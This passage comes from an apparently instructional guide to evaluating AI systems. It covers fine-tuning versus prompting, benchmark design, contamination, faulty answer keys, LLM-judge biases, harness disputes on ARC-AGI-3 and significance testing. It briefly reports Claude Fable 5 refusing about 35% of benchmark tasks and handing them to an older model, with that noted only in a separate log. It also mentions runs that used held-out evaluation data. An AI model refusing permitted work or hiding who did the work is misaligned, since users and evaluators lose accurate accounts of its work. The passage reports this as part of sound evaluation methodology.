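A parcel company with 10 million complaints a year would recover its money in about five weeks. A company with 100,000 a year would need ten years, and the tuned model would be out of date by then. The calculation also assumes equal accuracy. If the small model makes mistakes on an additional 2% of complaints and each mistake costs a dollar to fix, the extra mistakes cost an average of 2 cents per complaint, and the model never pays for itself.

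Optimising a prompt costs much less up front than fine-tuning. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 running GEPA with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini on all six tasks, and the average score rose from 53.0 to 65.2. A company should usually try this before it pays for training, if only to find out how much training could still add.

The company can protect privacy by running a model on its own computers, so that customers' letters never leave the building. That doesn't require fine-tuning, because an untuned open model can run there too. Fine-tuning becomes attractive when the model that fits on those computers isn't good enough with a prompt alone, but a fine-tuned model can memorise names and addresses from its training examples and repeat them later. One compromise is to have a trusted model remove personal details from a request before passing it to a stronger outside model. The PUPA task tests this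 setup, and GEPA improved performance on it more than GRPO did.

Prompting has an advantage when new models are released. The tuned model in the four-way comparison scores 76% with its best prompt, while the newest rented model in the earlier example scores 80% with only a carefully written one. The vendor can't transfer the tuned weights to a different model, so it would have to train again, although it could reuse the examples and the tests. Prompts are easier to transfer. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. These prompts added 9.0 points on average, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

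Prompting is also the better choice when the task keeps changing. If the company merges its deliveries and repairs departments, the vendor can edit two lines of the prompt and re-run its tests the same afternoon. If the vendor had fine-tuned a model, it would have to relabel thousands of complaints and train again.

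## Designing a benchmark and running every system on it alike

Every score for the complaint sorter so far comes from the same 400 complaints. Somebody had to pick those complaints, decide which department was right for each one, and write the software that compares a system's output with that answer. Any of these steps can favour one system over another, even when the evaluator runs every system the same way.

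### The task a test stands for

The evaluator should start by describing the work the tool will do. Rudd and colleagues recommend sorting real requests into categories, checking that the test covers them, and adding cases where users have reported problems. Suppose half of the company's complaints come through a web form and half come by letter. If all 400 test complaints came from the web form, the 78% doesn't measure how well the tool handles letters, which tend to be longer and raise several problems at once. If test scores are high but users are unhappy, Rudd and colleagues take that as a sign that the test isn't representative.

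Even a broad set of benchmarks can be a poor guide to a particular job. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch tried these two models and four others on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and no model met the standard on any task.

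On the research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. Benchmark questions with one correct answer rarely test for either fault, which may be why the index did not predict the gap. But Epoch's tasks are a narrow sample too, so a law firm would have to try both models on its own contracts rather than assume that Fable 5.2 would be 17 points better at checking them.

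### Where the questions come from

A company's own records are usually the best source because they resemble what the tool will receive, but they can still be unrepresentative. Complaints that clerks settled over the phone may never have reached the files, and Rudd and colleagues warn that user feedback tends to over-represent bad experiences. If the evaluator picked the 400 complaints from cases where a customer had written in a second time, the test would be much harder than the complaints the company normally receives.

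An evaluator can also have a language model write the test questions. This is cheap and avoids using real customers' letters, but people have to check the questions. An angry letter written by a model may be tidier than a real one, and a model may do better than other models on questions it wrote itself.

Choosing hard questions can bias a benchmark against the model used to choose them. Suppose two models each sort 70% of a large pool of complaints correctly and make their mistakes independently. If an evaluator builds a difficult test by keeping only the complaints that the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0% on it and the second still scores 70%, although they are equally good. Question writers introduce a milder form of this bias when they try their questions on one popular chatbot and keep those it answers incorrectly. It's better to filter with several models that are not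 part of the comparison.

### Keeping the test secret

ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation that tests models on puzzles, keeps three sets of questions. Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize sends the semi-private set to AI companies' servers when it tests their models, so those questions could gradually leak. It requires each company to agree not to retain them, and it turns off web search by default because a model that searched for a puzzle could leak it to the web. Very few people have access to the private set.

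Such an agreement is not always possible. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize at first declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's terms required Anthropic to keep the data. An evaluator sometimes has to choose between testing a new model immediately and keeping the test secret for the next one.

As a further check, ARC Prize compares scores on its public and semi-private sets. For ARC-AGI-2, whose two sets are about equally difficult, it accepts an outside team's result only if the two scores are within three percentage points of each other. A much higher public score would suggest the team had fitted its system to the published puzzles. This check can't detect a leak that affects both sets equally, so ARC Prize also replaces its benchmarks about once a year.

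Keeping the questions secret stops a model from memorising them, but it may still have trained on thousands of similar ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argues that leading models' reasoning is still limited by what their training covered, and that this has led to new forms of contamination. Whether such training is cheating depends on what the result is meant to show. A tool that sorts complaints should benefit from having seen many complaints, but a benchmark meant to test models on unfamiliar problems no longer does so if they have trained on similar ones.

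How much the test questions should differ from the development examples also depends on how broad the vendor's claim is, as Kapoor and colleagues argue in their work on agents. If the vendor claims only that its tool will sort this company's complaints, the test can use new complaints from the same company, preferably from later months. If the vendor says the tool will work for any company, the test should include companies whose complaints the vendor did not use in development. If the vendor says the tool can handle any office task, the test should include tasks the developers had not prepared for.

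Random splitting often makes the two sets too similar. One burst water main might produce 40 nearly identical complaints. If 30 end up among the examples the tool searches and 10 in the test, the tool only has to find the matching incident. The evaluator should put all 40 in the same set.

### Errors in the answer key

*A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models* (Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2024) describes faults in several well-known benchmarks. MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, had enough wrong answers that other researchers produced corrected versions. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, lacked tests needed to catch faulty programs. Some benchmark answers were right when released but have since become wrong, such as the name of a record holder.

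If the company's files give the wrong department for 20 of the 400 complaints, a perfect sorter scores only 95%. If the errors are random, they do little harm to a comparison. But suppose the clerks have always sent complaints about broken boilers to billing whenever the customer mentions a refund, although the company's rules assign them to repairs. A conventional program trained on the files learns the clerks' habit and is marked right. A language model given only the rules picks repairs and is marked wrong. The company could have two experienced clerks label the test complaints separately, without seeing any system's answer, and a third settle their disagreements.

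Correcting the answer key after the test can bias a comparison, because evaluators naturally look at the answers that a favoured system got "wrong", and some of these turn out to be right. Hand corrections to CORE-Bench Hard raised one system's score by almost 18 points. A comparison is fair only if every system gets the same review, so the evaluator should correct the key rather than individual scores, then re-score every system.

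SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in software projects, and a model solves one if its repair passes a set of tests. OpenAI paid programmers to screen the problems in 2024, and the benchmark became a standard measure of coding ability. Despite this screening, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in 2026 and gave two reasons.

One was that some tests rejected good repairs. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them (about 82). Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, on which the best published score at the time was about 81%. Faulty tests are probably less common among the 362 problems OpenAI did not audit, since it had picked ones that its models often failed.

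OpenAI's other reason was contamination. The bugs and their fixes had been public for years, and leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. Contamination and flawed tests make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that isn't in the description, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass, while an equally skilled model that hasn't will fail. A higher score near the top of the scale could therefore reflect better memory.

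Zhu and colleagues (2025) built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch such faults in tests of agents. It checks separately that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to measure, and that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, failed the second check because some of its airline requests were impossible and the correct outcome was to change nothing. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that faults of this kind can distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. A do-nothing agent takes almost no effort to run, and it serves the same purpose as the rule that sends every complaint to billing.

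### Room at the top and the bottom

A test can only compare systems on questions that some of them get right and others get wrong. Suppose every serious system sorts the same 280 of the 400 complaints correctly and all get the same 40 wrong. The remaining 80 then decide the ranking. A system that gets 60 of those right scores 85%, and one that gets 40 right scores 80%, so a gap of 25 percentage points on those 80 complaints shrinks to 5 points overall. Removing the 280 easy complaints would spread the scores out, but the scores would no longer estimate the share of the company's complaints that the tool will sort correctly.

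Some benchmarks now go from too hard to too easy within months, and at either extreme the scores don't separate good models from bad ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People could solve all of them. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the best model scored 0.51% at the launch in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. By September, one model had reached 99.9%.

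### Ways to grade an answer

Choosing a department from a list is easy to grade, but most of what people ask language models to write isn't, and each way of grading it has its own weaknesses.

| Method | Suitable for | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Numbers, names, choices from a list | Rejects a right answer in unexpected words |
| Running the code | Programs | Weak tests pass faulty programs, and narrow tests fail good ones |
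| Word overlap with a reference answer | Summaries, translations | Rewards the right words with the wrong meaning |
| Rubric, a list of points to award | Long answers with several required parts | Misses any fault that the list leaves out |
| Side-by-side preference | Overall quality, tone | Rewards length and polish, and can't show whether either answer is good enough |

Rudd and colleagues illustrate a flaw in word-overlap scores with summaries of the Apollo 11 mission. One summary copies most of the reference answer's phrases but says the astronauts landed on Mars. Another correctly says they gathered "moon rocks", where the reference uses "lunar samples". The first summary gets the higher score because it shares more words with the reference. In the studies that Laskar and colleagues review, language models' summaries often scored poorly on word overlap even though people preferred them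 to the alternatives.

People can grade by rubric or preference, but they are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use another language model as the judge. LLM judges have several known biases. They may favour whichever answer comes first, or answers from a model in their own family. Similarly, in Epoch AI's tests on real work, models preferred their own output to better work by people.

Answer length has a particularly strong effect on LLM judges. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024), an LLM judge compared a model's ordinary answers with those it gave when told to be concise or wordy. The concise answers won 22.9% of their comparisons, and the wordy ones won 64.3%. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. Human judges also like long and confident answers, so replacing the LLM judge with people does not remove the problem.

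Some precautions are simple. The evaluator can show each pair of answers in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. She can strip out headings and other formatting, and use a judge from a company whose models aren't in the test. Laskar and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of several models agreed with people more closely than a single judge did. A panel helps less if its members share a bias, and they may all prefer long answers.

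### Checking a judge against experts

Suppose the vendor's next product writes replies to complaints, and an LLM judge decides whether each reply is acceptable. To check the judge, the company has experienced clerks grade 200 replies without knowing which system wrote them. The clerks accept 160 and reject 40. The judge accepts 150 of the replies the clerks accepted and 16 of those they rejected.

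The judge agrees with the clerks on 150 + 24 = 174 replies, or 87%. That sounds high, but a judge that accepted everything would agree on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with what chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The clerks accept 80% of the replies and the judge accepts 83%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree with probability 0.80 × 0.83 + 0.20 × 0.17, or about 0.70. Kappa is therefore (0.87 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.57, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The clerks also disagree with each other sometimes, so the company should have two of them grade the same replies. If their kappa is only 0.6, the judge is about as good as another clerk.

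For comparing tools, the pattern of the judge's mistakes matters more than their number. This judge accepts 94% of good replies and 40% of bad ones. A tool with 80% good replies would score:

0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.83

By the same formula, a tool with 60% good replies would score 72%. The judge ranks the two tools correctly but shrinks the gap from 20 points to 11. If a third tool writes long, gracious replies, of which 70% are good, and their style leads the judge to accept 70% of the bad ones, it would score 87%, higher than the tool with 80% good replies.

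The 200 replies that the clerks grade should therefore include plenty from every system, and the company should calculate the judge's two acceptance rates separately for each system. If the rates differ much between systems, the company can't trust the judge's ranking, even if the judge's overall agreement with the clerks is high.

### The same conditions for every system

Once the questions and the grader are settled, the evaluator has to run the systems, and early research on language models often did this badly. Laskar and colleagues report that Balloccu and colleagues, also in 2024, audited 212 papers, most of them about OpenAI's ChatGPT, and classed 79.3% of the comparisons between models as unfair. One common fault was to compare scores from different parts of the same dataset. If a researcher tests ChatGPT on 100 of the 400 complaints and compares the result with another system's published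 score on all of them, the difference may come from which 100 she picked. The audit covers the first rush of papers on ChatGPT, so the 79.3% does not describe current research.

The audit also found that prompts were available for 90.6% of the papers and code for 53.3%, but only 29.3% stated the model version. The model behind a product can also change during a test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark and passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The system recorded the change in a separate log, not in its response. The evaluators then compared other models with Fable 5 once on the tasks it had done alone and once on the mixture that included Opus 4.8's work. A customer would receive the mixture. A researcher studying Fable 5 itself would leave out the tasks that Opus 4.8 had helped with, but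 doing so removes the topics that Fable 5 avoids.

Small changes to a prompt can affect models differently. Laskar and colleagues tried two published prompts that limited the length of a summary. One improved the scores of all three models they tested, compared with a prompt that set no limit. The other did not improve the scores of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They recommend testing with several prompts, since a single prompt may happen to suit one model.

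Laskar and colleagues found in earlier work that answer-extraction software can change a score by more than ten points on many tasks. They suggest having people read the responses that the software can't handle. Identical sampling settings aren't always fair. If one developer recommends a temperature of 0 and another recommends 1, any single value puts at least one model at a disadvantage. The evaluator can follow each developer's recommendation, or tune the temperature for every model on the validation set with the same number of trials.

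Tests with the same name may differ in all these ways. Laskar and colleagues compared two organisations' published rankings on MMLU and found Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fourth in one and thirteenth in the other. They attribute such disagreements to differences in how each organisation implemented the test.

### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

The largest recent disagreement about running conditions concerned ARC-AGI-3. Its score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number people needed when they first saw the game. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as those people did.

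ARC Prize reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal program that works the same way for every company's models. From one move to the next, a model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's own developer designed. It preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and, when the record gets too long, compresses it. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these scores for three leading models:

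| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the harness, but its figures for the other two models match their Provider Adapter scores. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had given Fable 5.2's Standard score as 79%. With either Standard score, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about ten points in the Standard harness and trails it by two in the Provider Adapter harness.

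The better scores also cost less, at least for an earlier OpenAI model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning effort, scored 62.7% for $26,098 in the Standard harness and 98.6% for $17,332 with the adapter. The model took fewer actions when it could reuse its earlier reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that the model still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none", so retaining earlier work improved scores on this benchmark more than reasoning harder about each move.

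Because the harness affects scores so much, comparing scores across the two columns is misleading. TNW, a technology news site, found that many reports of GPT-6 Astra's launch, including its own, had compared the new model's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter and the 7.8% from the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

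### A common harness or each system's best

The argument began in July 2026, when OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, something no sensible customer would do. OpenAI reran it with two features of its own service, one that retained the model's reasoning and one that compressed old material, and it scored 38.3%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's position is that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technical setup around it.

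ARC Prize replied that it used a standard setup without provider-specific settings so that comparisons would be fair. With a common harness, only the model changes, so a difference in scores is easier to explain. A common harness also keeps tuning budgets equal. If every company uses its own setup, a company with 50 engineers to spare for the benchmark will beat one with two, and outsiders can't tell how much of its lead comes from the model.

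But a common harness can still favor one company's models, because they may have had more training with the way it stores and passes on information. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older style of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features Anthropic's connection already offered. The wrapper first used on CORE-Bench Hard had similarly put Claude Opus 4.5 at a disadvantage.

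When everyone can use their best setup, that setup can also be much more specialized than two general-purpose settings. Zeng and colleagues built a wrapper called Schema especially for ARC-AGI-3. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. With unchanged Claude models, Schema scored 98.98% on the public games. Schema is impressive engineering, but the score is evidence about Schema as much as about Claude. Schema's developers could also study the public games while they built it.

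Their scoring rule also allowed Schema a second run. Schema ran with Claude Opus 4.8 on every game, then with the stronger Claude Fable 5 on any game that scored below 80, and the better of the two results counted. A user facing a new game has no official score for deciding when to switch models. A fair comparison would give every rival the same second run.

Unlike Schema, OpenAI's two settings can be switched on by any customer for any task. A reasonable rule is to allow features that ordinary users already have, state which ones each system used, and count anything built for the benchmark as a separate system. ARC Prize has moved in this direction and now publishes Standard and Provider Adapter results under separate labels. Researchers comparing models can use the Standard results, and companies that will use a developer's own service can use the Provider Adapter results.

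Evaluators who can run only one harness should trust the ranking more than the scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that rankings of agents tend to stay the same when the harness changes, even if absolute scores don't. ARC-AGI-3 is only a weak exception. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 change places when the adapter is used, but their scores with it are two points apart at the very top of the scale, and ARC Prize runs each test once.

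## Deciding whether a difference in scores is real

On the company's 400 test complaints, the vendor's tool picked the right department for 312 (78%) and the conventional program (TF-IDF with logistic regression) for 296 (74%). Another 400 complaints would have given different scores, and the tool's lead might have been eight points or nothing. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. A score is then an estimate of how a system would do on the whole pool, and we can use ordinary statistics to calculate how far off it is likely to be.

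### Treating the scores as separate samples

The standard error of a score is the typical size of its chance error. For a share p of n questions answered correctly, it is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives standard errors of 2.1 points for the tool and 2.2 for the conventional program. If they had sorted different complaints, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be √(2.1² + 2.2²), or about 3.0 points, making the four-point gap about 1.3 standard errors. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good systems would produce a gap that large only about 5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, which is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −1.9 to 9.9 points, so on this calculation the tool's lead could easily be luck.

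### Pairing the answers

But both systems sorted the same complaints, and that calculation ignores it. The same two totals can come from very different patterns of answers:

| | Similar mistakes | Mostly unrelated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 284 | 236 |
| Only the tool right | 28 | 76 |
| Only the conventional program right | 12 | 60 |
| Neither right | 76 | 28 |
| McNemar's statistic | 2.5 | 1.4 |

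McNemar's test uses only the complaints that exactly one system got right, since the others don't favour either. If the systems make similar mistakes, there are 40 of these complaints. If the systems were equally good, each of the 40 would be like a coin toss, and the number won by each system would typically differ by about √40, or 6.3. The actual difference is 16, which is about 2.5 times as large. Forty fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly less than 2% of the time, so the tool's lead is probably real. If the systems' mistakes are mostly unrelated, there are 136 such complaints and the ratio is 16/√136, or about 1.4, which is no stronger than the unpaired result.

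Pairing helps because some complaints are hard for everyone. If the 400 happen to include a lot of hard ones, both scores fall and the gap barely moves. The unpaired calculation counts that shared bad luck as uncertainty about the gap. Miller gives a formula that removes it, where r is the correlation between the two systems' results on each question:

standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

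If the two systems make similar mistakes, the correlation between their scores (r) is 0.73. The standard error of the difference then falls from 3.0 points to 1.6, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.9 to 7.1 points. The standard error is still 2.9 if their mistakes are mostly unrelated, because r is then only 0.07.

Evaluators should therefore publish the results for each question, or at least the paired standard error. When they don't, a reader can estimate the paired standard error with a rule of thumb. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the paired standard error of a gap was about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For the complaint sorter that is 2.1 points, which makes the gap about 1.9 standard errors. But the rule comes from pairs of language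 models, and a program that counts words may share fewer of a language model's mistakes than another language model would.

### Repeated runs and random seeds

A language model may also give different answers to the same question. Wang calls this variation prediction noise, and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. Asking every question several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but not data noise. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a model scoring around 50% must lead by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers the required lead to 8 points, and using both lowers it to 2–4 points.

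Miller calculates how much averaging several answers to each question reduces the variance of a score. If the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, so any further reduction requires more questions.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 instead, which would make the model always give its most likely answer. In a true-or-false version of the same example, the model would always get a question right if it previously had a 60% chance of doing so, and always get it wrong if it had a 40% chance. This moves the variation into the differences between questions, where averaging repeated answers can't reduce it.

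Setting the temperature to 0 does not make an agent's runs identical. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two wrappers on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs with the same settings ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one case, two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one run looked for the fault in a particular file and failed to repair it, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded.

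With the typical spread they found, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. Those runs would show which agent is better at these 500 repairs, but they wouldn't remove the data noise, so they can't show by themselves which agent is better at repairs in general.

A team that tests on a single task may see even more variation. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights. They scored the program by AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They paired each of three agents with each of two models and ran every pairing 52 times. Scores within a pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which was larger than the difference between the best and worst pairings' averages (0.0095). When they compared two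 agents using the same model on three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28–44% of the possible sets of runs.

Training and prompt optimisation add another layer of chance, because a second attempt with a different random seed produces a different model or prompt. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) separates the two layers for agents that improve themselves. It repeats the whole improvement process several times and tests each product several times. If τ² is the variance between products and σ² the variance between tests of one product, the average of M tests of a single product has variance:

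τ² + σ²/M

Running more tests shrinks only the σ² part. A vendor that fine-tunes one model and tests it 50 times has measured that model precisely, but still doesn't know whether the training method would work as well if it trained another model.

Evaluators who have little data often split it into training and test examples several times and average the scores. This reduces the effect of a lucky split, but ten splits of the same 400 complaints are not ten independent tests. An evaluator who treats them as independent will calculate a standard error that is too small.

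### Questions that share a source

All these formulas assume that the questions are unrelated. Suppose 12 of the 28 complaints that only the tool got right came from one burst water main. If the tool recognised one of them, it would probably recognise the rest, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 12. A clustered standard error accounts for this by adding up the results within each group before squaring them. The 12 related complaints contribute 12² = 144, and the other 28 complaints that only one system got right contribute 1 each. McNemar's statistic falls from 16/√40 ≈ 2.5 to 16/√172 ≈ 1.2, and the tool's lead is no longer significant.

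The correction can be just as large on real benchmarks. Miller found that accounting for clustering roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and rose by 10% on RACE-H, which has only about three questions per passage.

A bootstrap can do the same job by computer. The program draws groups at random from the real test, with replacement, until it has as many as the test contains. It then recalculates the gap between the two systems, keeping their answers to each question together. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) states the main requirement, which is that the unit of resampling should follow the unit of variation. For example,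 *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark in which agents collect facts about fruit-fly genes from research papers, resamples whole genes rather than single facts. It also points out that several influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and GAIA, were published without confidence intervals.

### Choosing the best of many versions

A confidence interval is also misleading if the vendor used the test to choose the tool. With 20 equally good prompts, as in the earlier example, the best score is inflated by 1.87 standard errors on average if the errors are independent. For standard errors of 2 points, that is about 3.7 points, almost all of the tool's four-point lead. If the errors have correlation r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to 2.6 points.

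Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated it with versions that all had the same true accuracy, about 60%, and a test of 500 questions. They also compared the best version with the best of three from an equally good rival:

| Versions tried | Inflation of the best score | How often it beat the rival |
|---|---|---|
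| 3 | 1.5 points | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 94% |

An ordinary confidence interval around the winner's score doesn't solve the problem, because it is centred on an inflated number. In a similar simulation, such intervals contained the true accuracy 95.7% of the time when there was one version and 49.3% of the time when there were 50.

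Zhang and colleagues propose a correction called SIREN, which is applied after the search for better versions has ended and a shortlist is fixed. It uses questions that were not part of the search and randomly splits them in half ten times. In each split, the scores on one half determine each version's weight, and those weights are used to average the scores on the other half. The final estimate is the mean of the ten weighted averages. A bootstrap then gives the confidence interval, accounting for each question's effect on both the weights and the scores. In simulations where the target was known, 93.9–95.9% of these intervals contained it, close to the intended 95%.

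They then tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions, using two tuning methods and four budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. On average, the best version's plain score was 1.85 points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimate was 0.24 points away from it.

Most of that contrast probably comes from the choice of reference value rather than the winner's curse. The reference value was the expected score of a rule that picks a version at random using SIREN's weights, which were nearly equal. At the setting used, a version that scored five points higher than another got only about 5% more weight. A company that deploys the best version should expect to beat that rule. When Zhang and colleagues judged each method against its own target, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the plain winner and 0.24 for SIREN. But the 0.22 is probably too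 low, because they treated the versions' observed averages as their true accuracy and so couldn't detect any luck in them. The real inflation was probably somewhere between 0.22 and 1.85 points.

Another correction, from Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, adds a little randomness to the choice of winner. This makes it possible to calculate a valid interval for whichever option wins, such as the top model on a leaderboard. However, *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that corrections can make an estimate so imprecise that a company can no longer tell whether to replace what it already uses. If the vendor can collect another few hundred complaints, a fresh test set is simpler than any correction.

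The top score may also come from a run that broke the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared 312 runs. Ten of them, including the seven with the highest scores, had trained on data reserved for evaluation or used information from the batch of flights they were scoring. They advise rejecting such runs before ranking the rest.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A similar problem arises when the vendor tests one version in many ways. Suppose the vendor compares the tool with the conventional program separately in 20 departments, and there is no real difference in any of them. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one result that is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The vendor could then advertise the result from whichever department favoured the tool.

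The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. Suppose the tool beats three baselines with p-values of 0.011, 0.020 and 0.040, where a p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the systems were equally good. Bonferroni's correction compares all three with 0.05/3, or about 0.017, so only the smallest passes. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first failure, so all three pass.

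Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. In one experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, switching models appeared to help one agent more than another by about two standard errors, just enough for significance. After Holm's correction for the three pairs of agents, the p-value was 0.095. An evaluator who names one main comparison before the test and treats the rest as exploratory doesn't need to correct the main one.

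### When a gap is not significant

A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be large. If the two systems' mistakes are mostly unrelated, the interval for the tool's lead runs from −1.7 to 9.7 points. The company can't conclude that the systems are equally good, since the tool could be almost ten points better.

The same caution applies when testing whether a model has got worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a one-sided version of McNemar's test for checking whether a model has lost accuracy after being compressed to run faster. A significant result is good evidence of a loss, but a non-significant one doesn't show that the model has kept its accuracy unless the test was large enough to detect a loss that would matter.

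To show that a cheaper system is good enough, the evaluator has to set a margin beforehand for how much worse it may score. The cheaper system is non-inferior if the whole confidence interval for its shortfall lies below the margin. Two systems are equivalent if the whole confidence interval for the difference in their scores lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

The cheaper version, which was the rented model with the tool's documents and its three calls used on repeated attempts, got 308 complaints right, against 312 for the full tool. That is a shortfall of one point. If only the full tool was right on 12 complaints and only the cheaper version on 8, the 95% interval for the shortfall runs from −1.2 to 3.2. The cheaper version is then non-inferior with a margin of 4 points but not with a margin of 3, so anyone who sets the margin after seeing the interval can choose the answer.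 The confidence level also has to be fixed in advance, because a 90% interval, which is usual for equivalence tests, would run from −0.8 to 2.8 and fit inside the 3-point margin.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this limit with their own method. They compared the SIREN rule from a single tuning run with the average result of repeating the whole tuning process, and decided beforehand to count a difference within one point as equivalent. The gap was 0.47 points, but its interval ran from −2.98 to 1.89, past the margin in both directions, so they could not conclude that the two were equivalent.

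### How many questions a test needs

The evaluator can work out before the test how many questions it will need. For a paired comparison with one answer per question, Miller's formula becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest gap worth detecting and d is the share of questions that exactly one system gets right. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The evaluator can estimate d from a small pilot test.

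| Gap to detect | One system right on 10% of questions | One system right on 34% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 480 | 1,660 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 6,660 |
| 1 point | 7,840 | 26,700 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. The 400 complaints were therefore a little too few to detect even a four-point gap between systems that make similar mistakes, and far too few to show whether the last point in the vendor's series of comparisons was real.

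Small tests also exaggerate the gains they detect. If the two systems make mostly unrelated mistakes, a difference measured on 400 complaints is significant only if it is at least 5.7 points. If the tool's true advantage is 4 points, every significant result in its favour will overstate that advantage.

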